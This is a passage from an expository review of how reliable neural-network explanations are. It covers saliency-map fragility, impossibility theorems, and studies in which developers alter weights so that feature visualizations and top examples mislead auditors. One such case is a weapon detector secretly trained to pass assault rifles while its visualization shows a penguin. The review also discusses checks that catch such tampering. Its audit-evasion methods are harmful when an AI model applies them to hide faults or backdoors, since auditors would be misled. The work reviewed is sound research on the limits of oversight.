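In the example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and $M$ is 10,000, which gives a limit of about 14. The actual maximum is 10. A test of the outputs can make $\varepsilon$ small, but it doesn't limit $M$.

Two networks can give the same outputs on all realistic pictures and still have different gradients. For example, if every realistic picture consists of two equally bright pixels, the models $S = x_1$ and $S = 5x_1 - 4x_2$ score each realistic picture identically, but their gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(5, -4)$. The gradients differ because they measure the effect of changing one pixel alone, which never happens in these pictures. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) states the general result that if realistic pictures form a thin surface within the space of all possible pictures, a function's values on that surface do not constrain its slopes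 at right angles to it.

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) confirmed in practice that explanations can change while a model's behaviour stays nearly the same. They altered ImageNet networks rather than the input images. This changed the saliency maps, including those from Grad-CAM, across the whole validation set, and lowered top-1 accuracy by about 2% and top-5 accuracy by about 1%.

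### Small changes to the picture

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small network, had classified correctly. The changes were too small to see. The network still gave every photograph the same label, with about the same confidence, but the maps from the gradient, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients changed. In one example, the network labelled a trailer truck correctly before and after the change, but the highlighted region moved from the truck to a cloud above it. The Integrated Gradients maps were the hardest to alter.

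Even with random noise of the same strength, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. Two unrelated maps would share only about 2%, so much of the ranking survived, and the overall shape of the maps changed little. Some noise is therefore tolerable when looking at the general area that a map highlights, but not when interpreting individual pixels.

Deliberate changes have a stronger effect than random ones because they add up across many pixels. Suppose a score depends on $w \cdot x$, where the picture has $d$ numbers and each has the same small weight, $1/\sqrt{d}$. Changes of size $\varepsilon$ with random signs mostly cancel and typically shift $w \cdot x$ by about $\varepsilon$. If all the changes push in the same direction, they shift it by $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. For color pictures, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388 at 224 by 224 pixels and about 55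 at 32 by 32, the size used in the CIFAR-10 dataset. Consistent with this, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the maps of CIFAR-10 pictures were harder to alter.

In this simple model, the change to the input that most affects the gradient also most affects the score, so the label would probably change too. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that in deeper networks the two changes can differ. A network whose answers are hard to change may therefore still have explanations that are easy to change.

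Methods that don't rely on gradients can have the same weakness. When *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) added noise to handwritten digits, the predicted probabilities barely changed, but the explanations from LIME and occlusion sometimes changed dramatically. LIME was the most sensitive method because it scores whole patches of the picture. Influence functions, which had some success at finding mislabeled training pictures, are also affected. On a task with roses and sunflowers, Ghorbani and colleagues made small changes to the input pictures, and on average only two of the five most influential training pictures stayed in the top five.

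Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that the saliency methods are broken, because a gradient map shows how sensitive the network is at one exact picture and may be correct for both the original and the altered picture. The network itself is fragile. This defense of the methods is sound for an engineer who wants to know the local sensitivity, but it doesn't help a doctor who uses the map to choose where to take a biopsy, since the doctor needs an answer that would also hold for a nearly identical scan.

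### Curvature as the cause, smoothing as a remedy

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) went further by choosing the new map in advance. They altered a photograph of a dog so that its map looked like that of a cat photograph. In another example, they made the map display a sentence stating that it had been manipulated. They tested six methods on 100 photographs each with VGG-16. The six included PatternAttribution, which had withstood the constant shift. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's output was on the order of 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results.

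Their explanation uses the set of all pictures that receive the same score. This set forms a surface, and the gradient at each picture is perpendicular to it. On a flat surface the perpendicular points the same way everywhere. On a sharply curved one, a short walk along the surface can turn it almost anywhere, although the score never changes. Write $n(p)$ for the gradient at picture $p$, scaled to length 1, $\lambda_{\max}$ for the largest curvature near $p$, and $d(p, p_0)$ for the shortest distance from $p$ to $p_0$ along the surface. The result is

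$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, p_0)$$

Two vectors of length 1 can differ by at most 2, so the bound is informative only when the right-hand side is below 2. The distance along a winding surface can also be much longer than the straight line between two pictures, so pictures that look the same to a person can have very different maps.

Much of the curvature comes from ReLU, whose graph has a sharp corner at zero. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced it with a rounded version called softplus,

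$$\text{softplus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta x}\big)$$

For large $\beta$, softplus is almost the same as ReLU. The second derivative of softplus at zero is $\beta/4$, so lowering $\beta$ from 100 to 1 makes it 100 times smaller. The curvature is provably at most $\beta$ times a constant that depends on the weights, so a lower $\beta$ also lowers the limit on how much a saliency map can change.

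The remedy is to compute the map with the rounded network and make predictions with the original one. With $\beta$ around 1, the maps of altered pictures looked like the original maps again for all six methods. SmoothGrad had a similar effect, and the researchers proved that the two kinds of smoothing are closely related for a network with one layer. The rounded network needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each.

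An attacker who knows about the smoothing can try to manipulate the smoothed map directly. When Dombrowski and colleagues did this, the maps resembled the target less than they did without smoothing, and the changes to the pictures were at least as visible. Smoothing therefore makes manipulation harder but does not rule it out.

Smoothing the network may also make the map less faithful, because the map then describes a network that nobody uses. Dombrowski and colleagues noticed that for small $\beta$ the gradient maps resemble those of Guided Backpropagation and LRP. Smoothed maps may therefore be stable because they share a flaw with those methods' maps, which hardly depend on the later layers. Running the weight-randomization test on smoothed maps would check this. Ghorbani and colleagues instead proposed changing the network itself, by limiting how nonlinear it can become during training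 or by rounding its inputs to a few levels.

### Replacing the visualizations of a whole layer

Feature visualizations depend even less on how a network processes photographs. Geirhos and colleagues call a visualization method unreliable if two units can have the same visualization but behave differently on the relevant test pictures. They showed this is possible for every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet). In one version each unit had a different class's visualization, and in another the visualizations showed the Mona Lisa.

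After all the visualizations in the layer were replaced, top-1 accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.146% to 68.744%, a difference of about 200 of the 50,000 validation photographs, and top-5 accuracy fell from 88.858% to 88.330%. In a ResNet-50, Geirhos and colleagues gave all 512 channels of a middle layer nearly the same visualization without changing either accuracy figure. They also report that the altered networks behaved as before on pictures unlike the training data.

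A model's feature visualizations can change while its behaviour stays the same because synthetic images are very different from natural ones. The search for a visualization starts from random noise and ends with an image that activates the unit far more strongly than photographs do. Training and accuracy tests use photographs, so they need not constrain how the unit responds to any of the images produced during the search. For example, a unit that responds to feathers in every photograph can have a visualization that shows a donut.

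The altered unit does respond to the synthetic donut, so the search made no error in producing it. The mistake is to infer from this synthetic image how the unit responds to photographs. Auditors make this kind of inference whenever they use a visualization to judge how a network will behave. Geirhos and colleagues separately examined whether it also fails for unaltered networks.

### Natural examples as a check

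In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024, revised 2026), Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues showed that a developer can replace a visualization without changing the architecture, so inspecting the architecture for parts that don't belong there is not a sufficient defense. They propose looking at the natural examples alongside the visualization, and tried this check on two altered networks.

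The first model was a ResNet-50 whose visualization for "wolf spider" now resembled a Dalmatian. Its accuracy had fallen from 76.13% to 75.13%. The second was a weapon detector built on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. The researchers had trained the detector on false labels so that it classified every assault rifle as harmless. They then altered the visualization of its activation direction for assault rifles to show a gentoo penguin. That direction still separated photographs of assault rifles from other photographs perfectly, and the detector still recognized 98.04% of other weapons, down from 99.30%.

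In both cases the natural examples still indicated the right answer. Bareeva and colleagues compared the 100 photographs with the strongest activation before and after the change, dividing the number in both sets by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.84 for the assault rifle and 0.56 for the wolf spider, so roughly 91 and 72 of the 100 photographs stayed the same. No penguin appeared among the top 100 for the assault rifle. For the wolf spider, a Dalmatian appeared only in first place, so an auditor would have to look at more than the top photograph.

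These figures compare a network with an earlier version of itself, but an auditor usually has only the finished version. She would have to notice that the photographs and the visualization don't match. That can also happen in a network that nobody has manipulated, because people often struggle to interpret synthetic images and some units respond to several unrelated things. The overlap figures don't show how often this check would raise a false alarm. Bareeva and colleagues add that the check relies on labeled test data and may work less well on unusual pictures.

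The check also assumes that the developer has not altered the natural examples. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* that this can be done. For the units they display from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they replaced almost all of the top photographs, and the network lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy. In another experiment, they made photographs of goldfish appear among the top ten for many of the layer's channels. The early layers, which detect edges and colors, were much harder to alter.

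The units only partly kept their old behavior. Nanfack and colleagues measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if all photographs keep their order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. After the top photographs were replaced, the correlation averaged 0.53 across the layer's channels, so two randomly chosen photographs kept their order about 77% of the time. The top of the ranking changed far more than the rest. The researchers also checked whether each unit's old role had moved to another unit, and found little sign of this.

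Their most worrying experiment concerned gender bias. They altered 200 units near the end of AlexNet that responded most strongly to photographs of people, so that the units' top photographs were more evenly balanced between men and women. For one unit, the measure of balance almost doubled. The network's answers stayed about as biased as before. On photographs of baseball players, the gap in accuracy between the two gender groups went from 76.92 to 73.07 percentage points. An auditor who judged the network by its units' top photographs would have wrongly concluded that it had become much less biased.

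In these 2023 experiments, the synthetic images mostly stayed the same. One unit's visualization still suggested cats even though most of the unit's top photographs showed goldfish. An auditor could have noticed the conflict by comparing the two kinds of image, as in the spider and rifle cases.

That protection also has a limit. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) altered AlexNet and ResNet-50 to change the top natural images and the synthetic images together, while preserving the networks' performance. In the altered AlexNet layers, most channels had the same top natural images and the same synthetic image. An auditor would find that the two kinds of evidence agreed, although so many matching channels should make her suspicious.

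Bareeva and colleagues object that this method preserves a network's accuracy but doesn't explicitly preserve its internal activations, so it may have changed how the network works and not only how its explanations look. This matters for interpretation because natural examples directly record how a unit responds to photographs, and they can't be changed without changing its response to at least the strongest ones. But the distinction matters little to an auditor who cares about the network's answers, since she would still see new explanations for a network that gives the same answers as before.

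The 2024 experiments by Nanfack and colleagues also covered circuits, which are small groups of connected units that together compute a feature. Circuits found by removing unimportant connections were fairly robust when the team altered only the visualizations. The team then designed a second manipulation that successfully targeted the circuits themselves.

### Who could do this

All the deliberate changes to visualizations and natural examples require control of the network's weights, which a developer under audit has but an outsider usually doesn't. The results matter little to an engineer inspecting her own network, but an engineer who downloads a trained network from a stranger is in nearly the same position as an auditor.

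Changing the saliency map of a single picture takes less control than altering the network, but the attacks by Ghorbani et al. and Dombrowski et al. still use the network's gradients, so the attacker needs access to its weights. The attacker also has to supply the picture. An auditor can avoid this risk by choosing her own photographs, but that doesn't help if the developer has altered the network, as the results of Heo et al. show.

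Geirhos and colleagues present their manipulations mainly as a proof of concept, and say they don't know whether such an audit will ever be realistic. They still conclude that feature visualization is not a reliable auditing tool for someone who didn't train the network. They recommend using it to form ideas and confirming those ideas with other methods. This is reasonable advice even if deception is rare, because an auditor can't tell from the visualization alone whether it is deceptive.

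An auditor has one advantage over the developer, who in Geirhos and colleagues' scenario cannot control the visualization method's settings or its random starting point. Bareeva and colleagues assume that the developer knows roughly how the search will start, so an auditor could keep her settings secret and begin from unusual images. It is unclear how much this would help, because their manipulation worked with several versions of feature visualization, and they report preliminary evidence that it also works with MACO.

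She can also test the model's behavior directly. The weapon detector classified every assault rifle as harmless, so testing it on labeled rifle photographs would have exposed the fault whatever the visualization showed. But such tests find only the faults she thinks to look for. She can't test for a backdoor whose trigger she doesn't know. Synthesized images are most useful in that case, and a dishonest developer would also gain most from replacing them.

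## What the most activating image can and cannot reveal about a unit

A feature visualization may mislead even in an unaltered network. Geirhos and colleagues looked for signs of this in an ordinary Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet). They then asked how much a person could learn about a unit from its most activating input if the search for that input worked perfectly.

### Visualizations and photographs in the layers before the last

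If the visualization of a "cat" output shows what the network looks for in cats, it should activate many of the same earlier units as photographs of cats do, such as units for paws. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues ran two pictures through the network, listed all the activations in one layer for each, and computed the rank correlation between the lists. They compared photographs of the same class, photographs of different classes, and photographs of a class with its visualizations. Write $s$, $d$ and $v$ for the average correlations in these three comparisons. The score for a layer is

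$$\frac{v-d}{s-d}$$

The score is 1 when a visualization is as similar to photographs of its class as they are to one another, and 0 when it is no more similar to them than a photograph of another class is. For example, if $s = 0.30$, $d = 0.20$ and $v = 0.21$, the score is 0.1.

The researchers used ten random classes with ten visualizations each, and left out photographs the network misclassified. They sampled the pairs because comparing all of ImageNet's validation photographs in all 138 layers and sublayers would have taken about 1,800 years. The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. A score near 0 means that a visualization of a cat resembled a photograph of a cat about as much as a photograph of a pizza would. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern.

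A reviewer asked whether the visualizations scored low simply because they are unlike the training photographs. The researchers computed new baselines from photographs in two other datasets, one with no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these datasets were still much more similar to one another than visualizations were to ImageNet photographs. An ordinary change of dataset therefore doesn't explain the result, although visualizations may differ from photographs far more than these datasets differ from ImageNet.

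Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. Their result is good evidence against using a visualization to infer the intermediate steps of that processing. For example, a visualization that shows paws may not activate the paw units that photographs of cats activate.

The result is weaker evidence that the visualization shows the wrong features. The correlation compares activations position by position, and visualizations often repeat a pattern across the whole frame, whereas most ImageNet photographs show one object near the center. Paws in unusual places could lower the score even if they activated the right channel. The score is also unstable in layers where $s$ and $d$ are close, and Geirhos and colleagues excluded only layers where they differed by less than 0.01. Some dissimilarity is desirable, since a visualization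 is supposed to leave out the sofas and lawns that accompany cats in photographs. The researchers accept differences in low-level features but argue that layers that respond to object parts should still show similarity.

A high score would not prove that a visualization is correct either. Suppose that every cow in the training data stands on grass and that a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of cows on grass would pass the test and still mislead the viewer. Natural examples pass automatically because they are photographs. The researchers recommend the test as a minimum requirement for new visualization methods. So far, their evidence covers only the output units of one network, but people need visualizations most for units in the middle layers.

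### What the extremes of a function leave open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit that applies even to a perfect search. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that takes a picture $x$ with pixel values between 0 and 1 and returns an activation between 0 and 1. A perfect search would find the pictures with the lowest and highest activations, $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$, along with those activations, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$. From these, the viewer has to predict $f(x)$ for other pictures, using any rule she likes.

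One rule is to guess the midpoint every time. Since every activation lies between the two extremes, the error is never more than half the range:

$$\left| f(x) - \frac{f_{\min}+f_{\max}}{2} \right| \le \frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

The theorem is that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error. For every unit and every rule, there is another unit with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some picture.

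Two functions of a single pixel show why:

$$f_1(x) = x^{10}, \qquad f_2(x) = 1-(1-x)^{10}$$

Both functions increase throughout, from a minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ to a maximum of 1 at $x = 1$, but at $x = 0.5$, $f_1$ is about 0.001 and $f_2$ is about 0.999. A viewer who knows only the extremes can't tell the functions apart, so she must make the same guess for both. If she guesses 0.5, she is off by about 0.499 in each case, and any other guess is worse for one of them. The general proof uses two piecewise linear functions, one that stays at the minimum until halfway and then climbs, and another that reaches the maximum by halfway.

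The theorem requires a large error on only one picture, but $f_1$ and $f_2$ are far apart almost everywhere. Their average distance over the interval is 9/11, or about 0.82.

The viewer can't even tell which extreme an activation is closer to, since at 0.5 one function is near its minimum and the other near its maximum. Judging this is similar to the two-choice task, but harder. People beat chance on the two-choice task with synthetic images, but they lost nearly all of that advantage when Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme photographs.

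Knowing what kind of function the unit computes might help. The table shows what the extremes guarantee for each kind that Geirhos and colleagues list.

| What the viewer knows about the function | Can she predict its value, at least roughly? | Can she tell which extreme it is closer to? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network with the lowest possible average error on its task | No | No |
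| It never changes faster than a known rate $L$ | No | Only if $L$ is small |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (curves upward) | No | No |
| It is linear, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" means that the extremes determine the function everywhere. "No" means that for nearly every function of that kind, there is another function with the same extremes that the viewer's rule predicts incorrectly, though her predictions may sometimes be right.

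A function's minimum and maximum may not determine its other values, even if the function is linear. They do determine a linear function of one input, because two points fix a line, but two pixels are enough to break this. The functions $0.1 + 0.9x_1 - 0.1x_2$ and $0.9 + 0.1x_1 - 0.9x_2$ both have their minimum of 0 at $(0, 1)$ and their maximum of 1 at $(1, 0)$. When both pixels are white, at $(1, 1)$, the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1.

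A known limit on how fast a unit's activation can change helps predict its response to other images if the limit is strict. Suppose the activation has its minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and its maximum of 1 at $x = 1$. If it can't change faster than 1.5 per unit of $x$, it must be between 0.25 and 0.75 at the midpoint, but with a limit of 2 it could be anything from 0 to 1. Any such limit makes the response predictable for images very close to the most activating one, but photographs are not close to synthetic images.

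Convexity rules out $f_2$, but $x$ and $x^{1000}$ are both convex and have the same extremes. At $x = 0.99$, the first is 0.99 and the second is less than 0.0001. Geirhos and colleagues prove that the error for convex functions can be at least a quarter of the range, and this example shows it can be almost half.

The theorem concerns the maximum without regularization, and regularization can add information. Suppose a linear unit computes $w \cdot x$, and the search fixes the overall length of $x$ instead of limiting each pixel. The most activating image is then proportional to $w$, so it shows the unit's weights. Geirhos and colleagues mention that regularization could make visualizations of linear units reliable. The argument doesn't apply to deep networks, because their gradients vary between images.

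The theorem also gives no reason to prefer natural examples to synthetic images. Two simple functions can agree on their five or ten highest points and still differ near those points, and the researchers expect their proofs to extend to this case.

### A similar limit for Integrated Gradients and SHAP

Two of the researchers behind that theorem had already helped to prove a limit for saliency maps. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, considered methods with two properties that people often cite in their favor. A method is complete if its entries add up to the model's output for the picture minus its average output over a baseline $\mu$:

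$$\sum_j E_j(x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

Completeness creates a problem even with only one feature. If the baseline is 0 and the input is $x = 1$, every complete method must assign the feature $f(1) - f(0)$. Model A computes $f(x) = x$. Model B rises linearly from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1.1 at $x = 0.9$, then falls along $2 - x$. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so the feature gets an attribution of 1 in both. But increasing the feature slightly from $x = 1$ raises A's output and lowers B's. The gradient distinguishes them, because it is 1 for A and −1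 for B.

Models that behave the same near an input can also get different entries. If an engineer changed model A's output at 0 to 5 but left the model unchanged near $x = 1$, its entry would drop from 1 to −4.

The theorem generalizes the first problem. A user wants to decide from the saliency map which of two behaviors a model has near the input, for instance whether its output rises or falls with a feature. Let specificity be the guaranteed probability that she recognizes the first behavior when it is present, and sensitivity the same for the second. For every complete and linear method,

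$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

No way of reading the map can guarantee better results than a coin flip, which gives 0.5 for both. There are two models that show the two different behaviors but have the same map, so the user can't tell them apart by reading it.

The theorem applies only when the feature can vary continuously around the input, the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about, and the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behavior in question with linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the last condition. A user who knows that the model is linear can still rely on the map.

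Bilodeau and colleagues also considered average performance. They asked how often the entry and the slope at $x = 1$ have different signs for models of the form $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. If $n = 2$ and the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.5, the entry is $0.5a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. The signs then differ whenever $a$ is between 0.5 and 2, which happens 29% of the time.

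The paper gives a range of 25% to 50% for the error rate, with a condition only on the average of $X^n$, but the error rate also depends on the average of $X$. The range is correct for baselines that average zero. With a single baseline value of 0.8, which meets the stated condition, the signs differ only 2% of the time. A user with a baseline close to the input may get a much lower error rate.

The researchers then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested whether saliency methods could predict whether the output would rise or fall, or identify the features with the largest effects. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

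The image result is weak evidence about how people use saliency maps, because people look at whole regions and the researchers treated each pixel as a separate feature. One pixel has so little influence that very small changes sometimes had no measurable effect on the output. The theorem extends to groups of features, so its worst case still applies, but in Colin and colleagues' experiment, Integrated Gradients maps helped people predict a classifier's answers for leaves.

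Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model, for instance by changing the feature many times and recording the output.

### How far the proofs apply to trained networks

Both theorems concern the worst case, showing that misleading units and models exist but not how often training produces them. Geirhos and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that their counterexamples are simple functions and come in large families, so a network could easily learn one. How often this happens depends on the data and the training algorithm, and they leave that question open.

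The two-choice experiments suggest that trained units are usually easier to interpret than the worst case, since people beat chance using only synthetic images. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, because a viewer whose guesses fit some functions must do badly on others and can't tell in advance which kind she has. That is true across all possible functions, but an engineer deals only with the functions that training produces. She could measure how often her interpretations are right on some units and expect a similar rate on similar units, though her confidence would then come from those tests and not from the visualization.

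According to the theory, units closer to linear should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues checked this for 84 units of Inception-V1 that Zimmermann and colleagues had tested with people. For each unit, they started the optimization from 20 natural examples and measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps. People did better on units whose gradient changed direction less during the first few steps (rank correlation −0.36). But a measure based on the whole path had almost no correlation with people's accuracy (0.02), and Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

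A more practical reply is that visualizations were never meant to be used alone. Olah and colleagues advised combining them with natural examples and other methods, and Geirhos and colleagues repeat this advice. In 2021 Cammarata and colleagues used visualizations to help understand the curve detectors in Inception-V1, then wrote the weights of such detectors by hand. This is a strong check on their account, because a mistaken one would be unlikely to produce a working detector. But curves are simple shapes, and doing the same for a unit that responds to dogs' heads would be much harder.

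In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the last pooled activations of a ResNet-18. The autoencoder is a small network that rewrites those activations as a few active features. For one feature, activation maximization produced round objects with the texture of a golf ball, and saliency maps marked golf balls in photographs. To test what such features do, Flovik changed the weights of the model's last layer. Suppressing the main "church" feature this way reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and had little effect on other classes.

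The change in accuracy is better evidence than the images because it measures an effect on the network's answers. But this example is an easy one, because the network had only ten very different classes to distinguish and the features came from the layer just before the class scores, where one would expect a feature for each class.

### Synthetic images that stay closer to photographs

Several recent methods try to avoid the unnatural images that unconstrained maximization produces. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a synthetic image until its activations in a few layers have the same distribution as those of reference photographs, rather than maximizing a unit's activation. For an output unit, the references are random photographs of its class. For a unit in the middle of the network, they are the crops of training images that activate it most.

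Suppose a channel has activations of 3, 9 and 1 at three positions in the synthetic image, and 2, 4 and 6 in a reference photograph. VITAL pairs the values by rank, so the targets for the three positions are 4, 6 and 2. The error is the average squared difference:

$$\frac{(3-4)^2+(9-6)^2+(1-2)^2}{3} \approx 3.7$$

The optimizer therefore lowers the activation of 9, whereas activation maximization would usually raise it. This also discourages repeated patterns, which produce more high activations than a photograph would.

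If the visualization matched everything in the reference images, it would again include the branch under the bird. For units in the middle layers, Görgün and colleagues therefore weight each activation by its relevance to the unit, computed with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP). How well this removes the branch depends on how accurately LRP measures relevance, and Sixt and colleagues showed that the maps from one common LRP variant hardly depend on the output they are supposed to explain.

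The table compares VITAL with MACO, which Fel and colleagues had tested with people. It shows how often the network under study and CLIP, used as an independent check, classified each class's visualization correctly.

| Network | Own answer, MACO | Own answer, VITAL | CLIP, MACO | CLIP, VITAL | CLIP, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 29.4% | 99.9% | 12.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 66.1% | 100.0% | 7.2% | 63.5% | 65.7% |
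| DenseNet-121 | 9.2% | 99.9% | 9.3% | 58.7% | 70.6% |
| ViT-L-16 | 44.3% | 99.8% | 3.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 24.9% | 89.6% | 17.5% | 56.0% | 65.8% |

CLIP recognized VITAL's images almost as often as photographs, and slightly more often when the images were generated from one of the transformers. Testing whether a network recognizes images generated from it is a weaker test. ResNet-50 recognized 100% of the images generated from it by DeepInversion, an older method that raises the class score directly, but CLIP recognized only 29.9% of them.

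Görgün and colleagues also tested the images with 58 people. Participants rated VITAL's images as better matches for class names and for the crops that activate a unit in a middle layer. For output units, participants' own descriptions of VITAL's images were closer to the class name. VITAL also did best in a multiple-choice study that followed Fel and colleagues' protocol.

These results show that people can recognize what VITAL's images depict. They are weaker evidence that the images are accurate, because VITAL constructs its images to resemble the reference photographs, and one task asked people to rate that resemblance. For example, the visualizations for "pineapple" showed groups of fruit, which the researchers took as a sign that the network had overfitted to such pictures. But if the reference photographs often show groups of fruit, VITAL's images might show them whether or not the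 network needs them. For the same reason, an auditor who compares a VITAL image with natural examples does not have two independent pieces of evidence.

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, start from a real photograph and replace the gradient that guides the search. In ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU passes the gradient back only if its input was positive. Their version also passes back part of the gradient when the input was slightly negative, for example 31% if it was half a standard deviation below zero. After ten steps toward "ostrich", photographs without ostriches showed recognizable necks, eyes and beaks, while ten steps along the ordinary gradient for various classes produced mostly noise.

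Across three networks, the new direction did better than the gradient in 46 of 60 comparisons on automatic scores for saliency maps. However, the softened backward pass no longer exactly describes the network that makes the predictions, which is also a concern with the smoothed maps of Dombrowski and colleagues. The examples change with the target class, so the method doesn't seem to share the main flaw of Guided Backpropagation.

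Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose to explain a feature with a whole distribution of pictures instead of a single maximum. Let $p(x)$ be the distribution of natural pictures and $s(x)$ the feature's activation. They look for a distribution $q$ that reaches a chosen average activation while staying as close as possible to $p$. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(q/p)$ over pictures drawn from $q$. The solution is

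$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the feature counts and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose that 90% of natural pictures have an activation of 0, 9% have an activation of 1 and 1% have an activation of 2. If $\beta = 2.3$, the formula multiplies these shares by about 1, 10 and 100, and after rescaling they are 32%, 32% and 36%. A viewer would see strong, moderate and inactive cases, whereas the top natural examples would come only from the rarest group.

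This distribution contains much more information than a maximum. Anyone who knew $p$, $q$ and $\beta$ exactly could calculate $s(x)$ for every natural picture, up to a constant, as $\log(q/p)/\beta$, so the theorem about extremes doesn't apply. In practice, people see only a few samples, and in the example a third of those would not activate the feature.

In a simulation with two-dimensional points, Zhou and colleagues compared their formula with a strict cutoff, which keeps only pictures with activations above a threshold. At the same average activation of 7, the formula's distribution was closer to the original (a distance of 0.51, against 0.62 for the cutoff, on a scale from 0 to 1). It also changed less when they raised the target average slightly (0.019, against 0.035). These results support the mathematics but don't show that the formula helps people understand features better.

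To produce realistic pictures, one method steers a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, toward high activation of a feature in the vision model DINOv3. This again makes it hard to tell which details come from the generator, a problem that Görgün and colleagues also cite as a reason for caution about diffusion models.

### Testing visualizations on a model of the brain

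Researchers rarely know what a unit in the middle of a network responds to, so they can't easily check a visualization against the right answer. They do know what some regions of the brain respond to. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) visualized regions in TRIBE v2, a model from Meta that predicts brain activity from the activations of a video network. They searched for still images that raised the predicted activity of one region above that of the rest of the cortex. They ran the search five times for each of seven regions, using the same settings for all of them.

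The results agreed well with what neuroscientists know about most of the regions. For the early visual areas V1 to V4, the images progressed from dense fields of small edges to larger curves. For the fusiform face area, which responds to faces, they contained eyes, noses and mouths. The middle temporal area responds to motion, and its images showed streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, although the search could produce only still images. The result was weakest for the parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes and buildings. Its images showed parallel lines, which Bladon and Bent were unwilling to identify as places.

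This is evidence that activation maximization can recover real selectivity without a generator that can already produce faces. But the test used large regions of a brain model, each averaged over 38 to 523 points on the cortex, and a single unit may respond to less familiar things. The researchers also knew which region each image was meant to activate when they judged it. People who recognize a face in an image generated for the face area might not have thought of faces without the label.

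The images were also extreme. Bladon and Bent's main image for the face area had a predicted activation of 0.339, about four times that of the one face photograph they tried (0.080). A color version reached 0.343, but its pink and teal texture made the face harder to see. The image with the clearest face also didn't have the highest activation in its group. Bladon and Bent disclose that they substituted it for one of the five original results in their published grid.

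They advise choosing a representative image by looking at several runs instead of taking the image with the highest activation. That produces clearer figures, but someone who expects a face will tend to pick the image that looks most like one. A fairer test would be to show all the images to people who don't know the targets and ask them to match each image to one of the seven regions.

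## Random-network controls for features found in language models

The reasoning behind the weight-randomization test also applies to language models. If a method finds equally convincing features in a trained model and an untrained one, how convincing they look is no evidence that the trained model learned them. Several groups have run this control on sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for interpreting language models.

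### From activations to labeled features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Each layer then updates these lists. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than there are numbers in a list, and rewrites each list $x$ as a sum of a few of them:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

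Here $b$ is a constant, $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $z_j$ is the feature's activation, which is zero for most features. The encoder computes the activations from $x$, and the decoder stores the directions. Suppose the directions are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The list $(3, 4)$ is 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, but it is also 5 times the third, so one active feature can describe it. Researchers hope each feature stands for one concept, unlike many single units.

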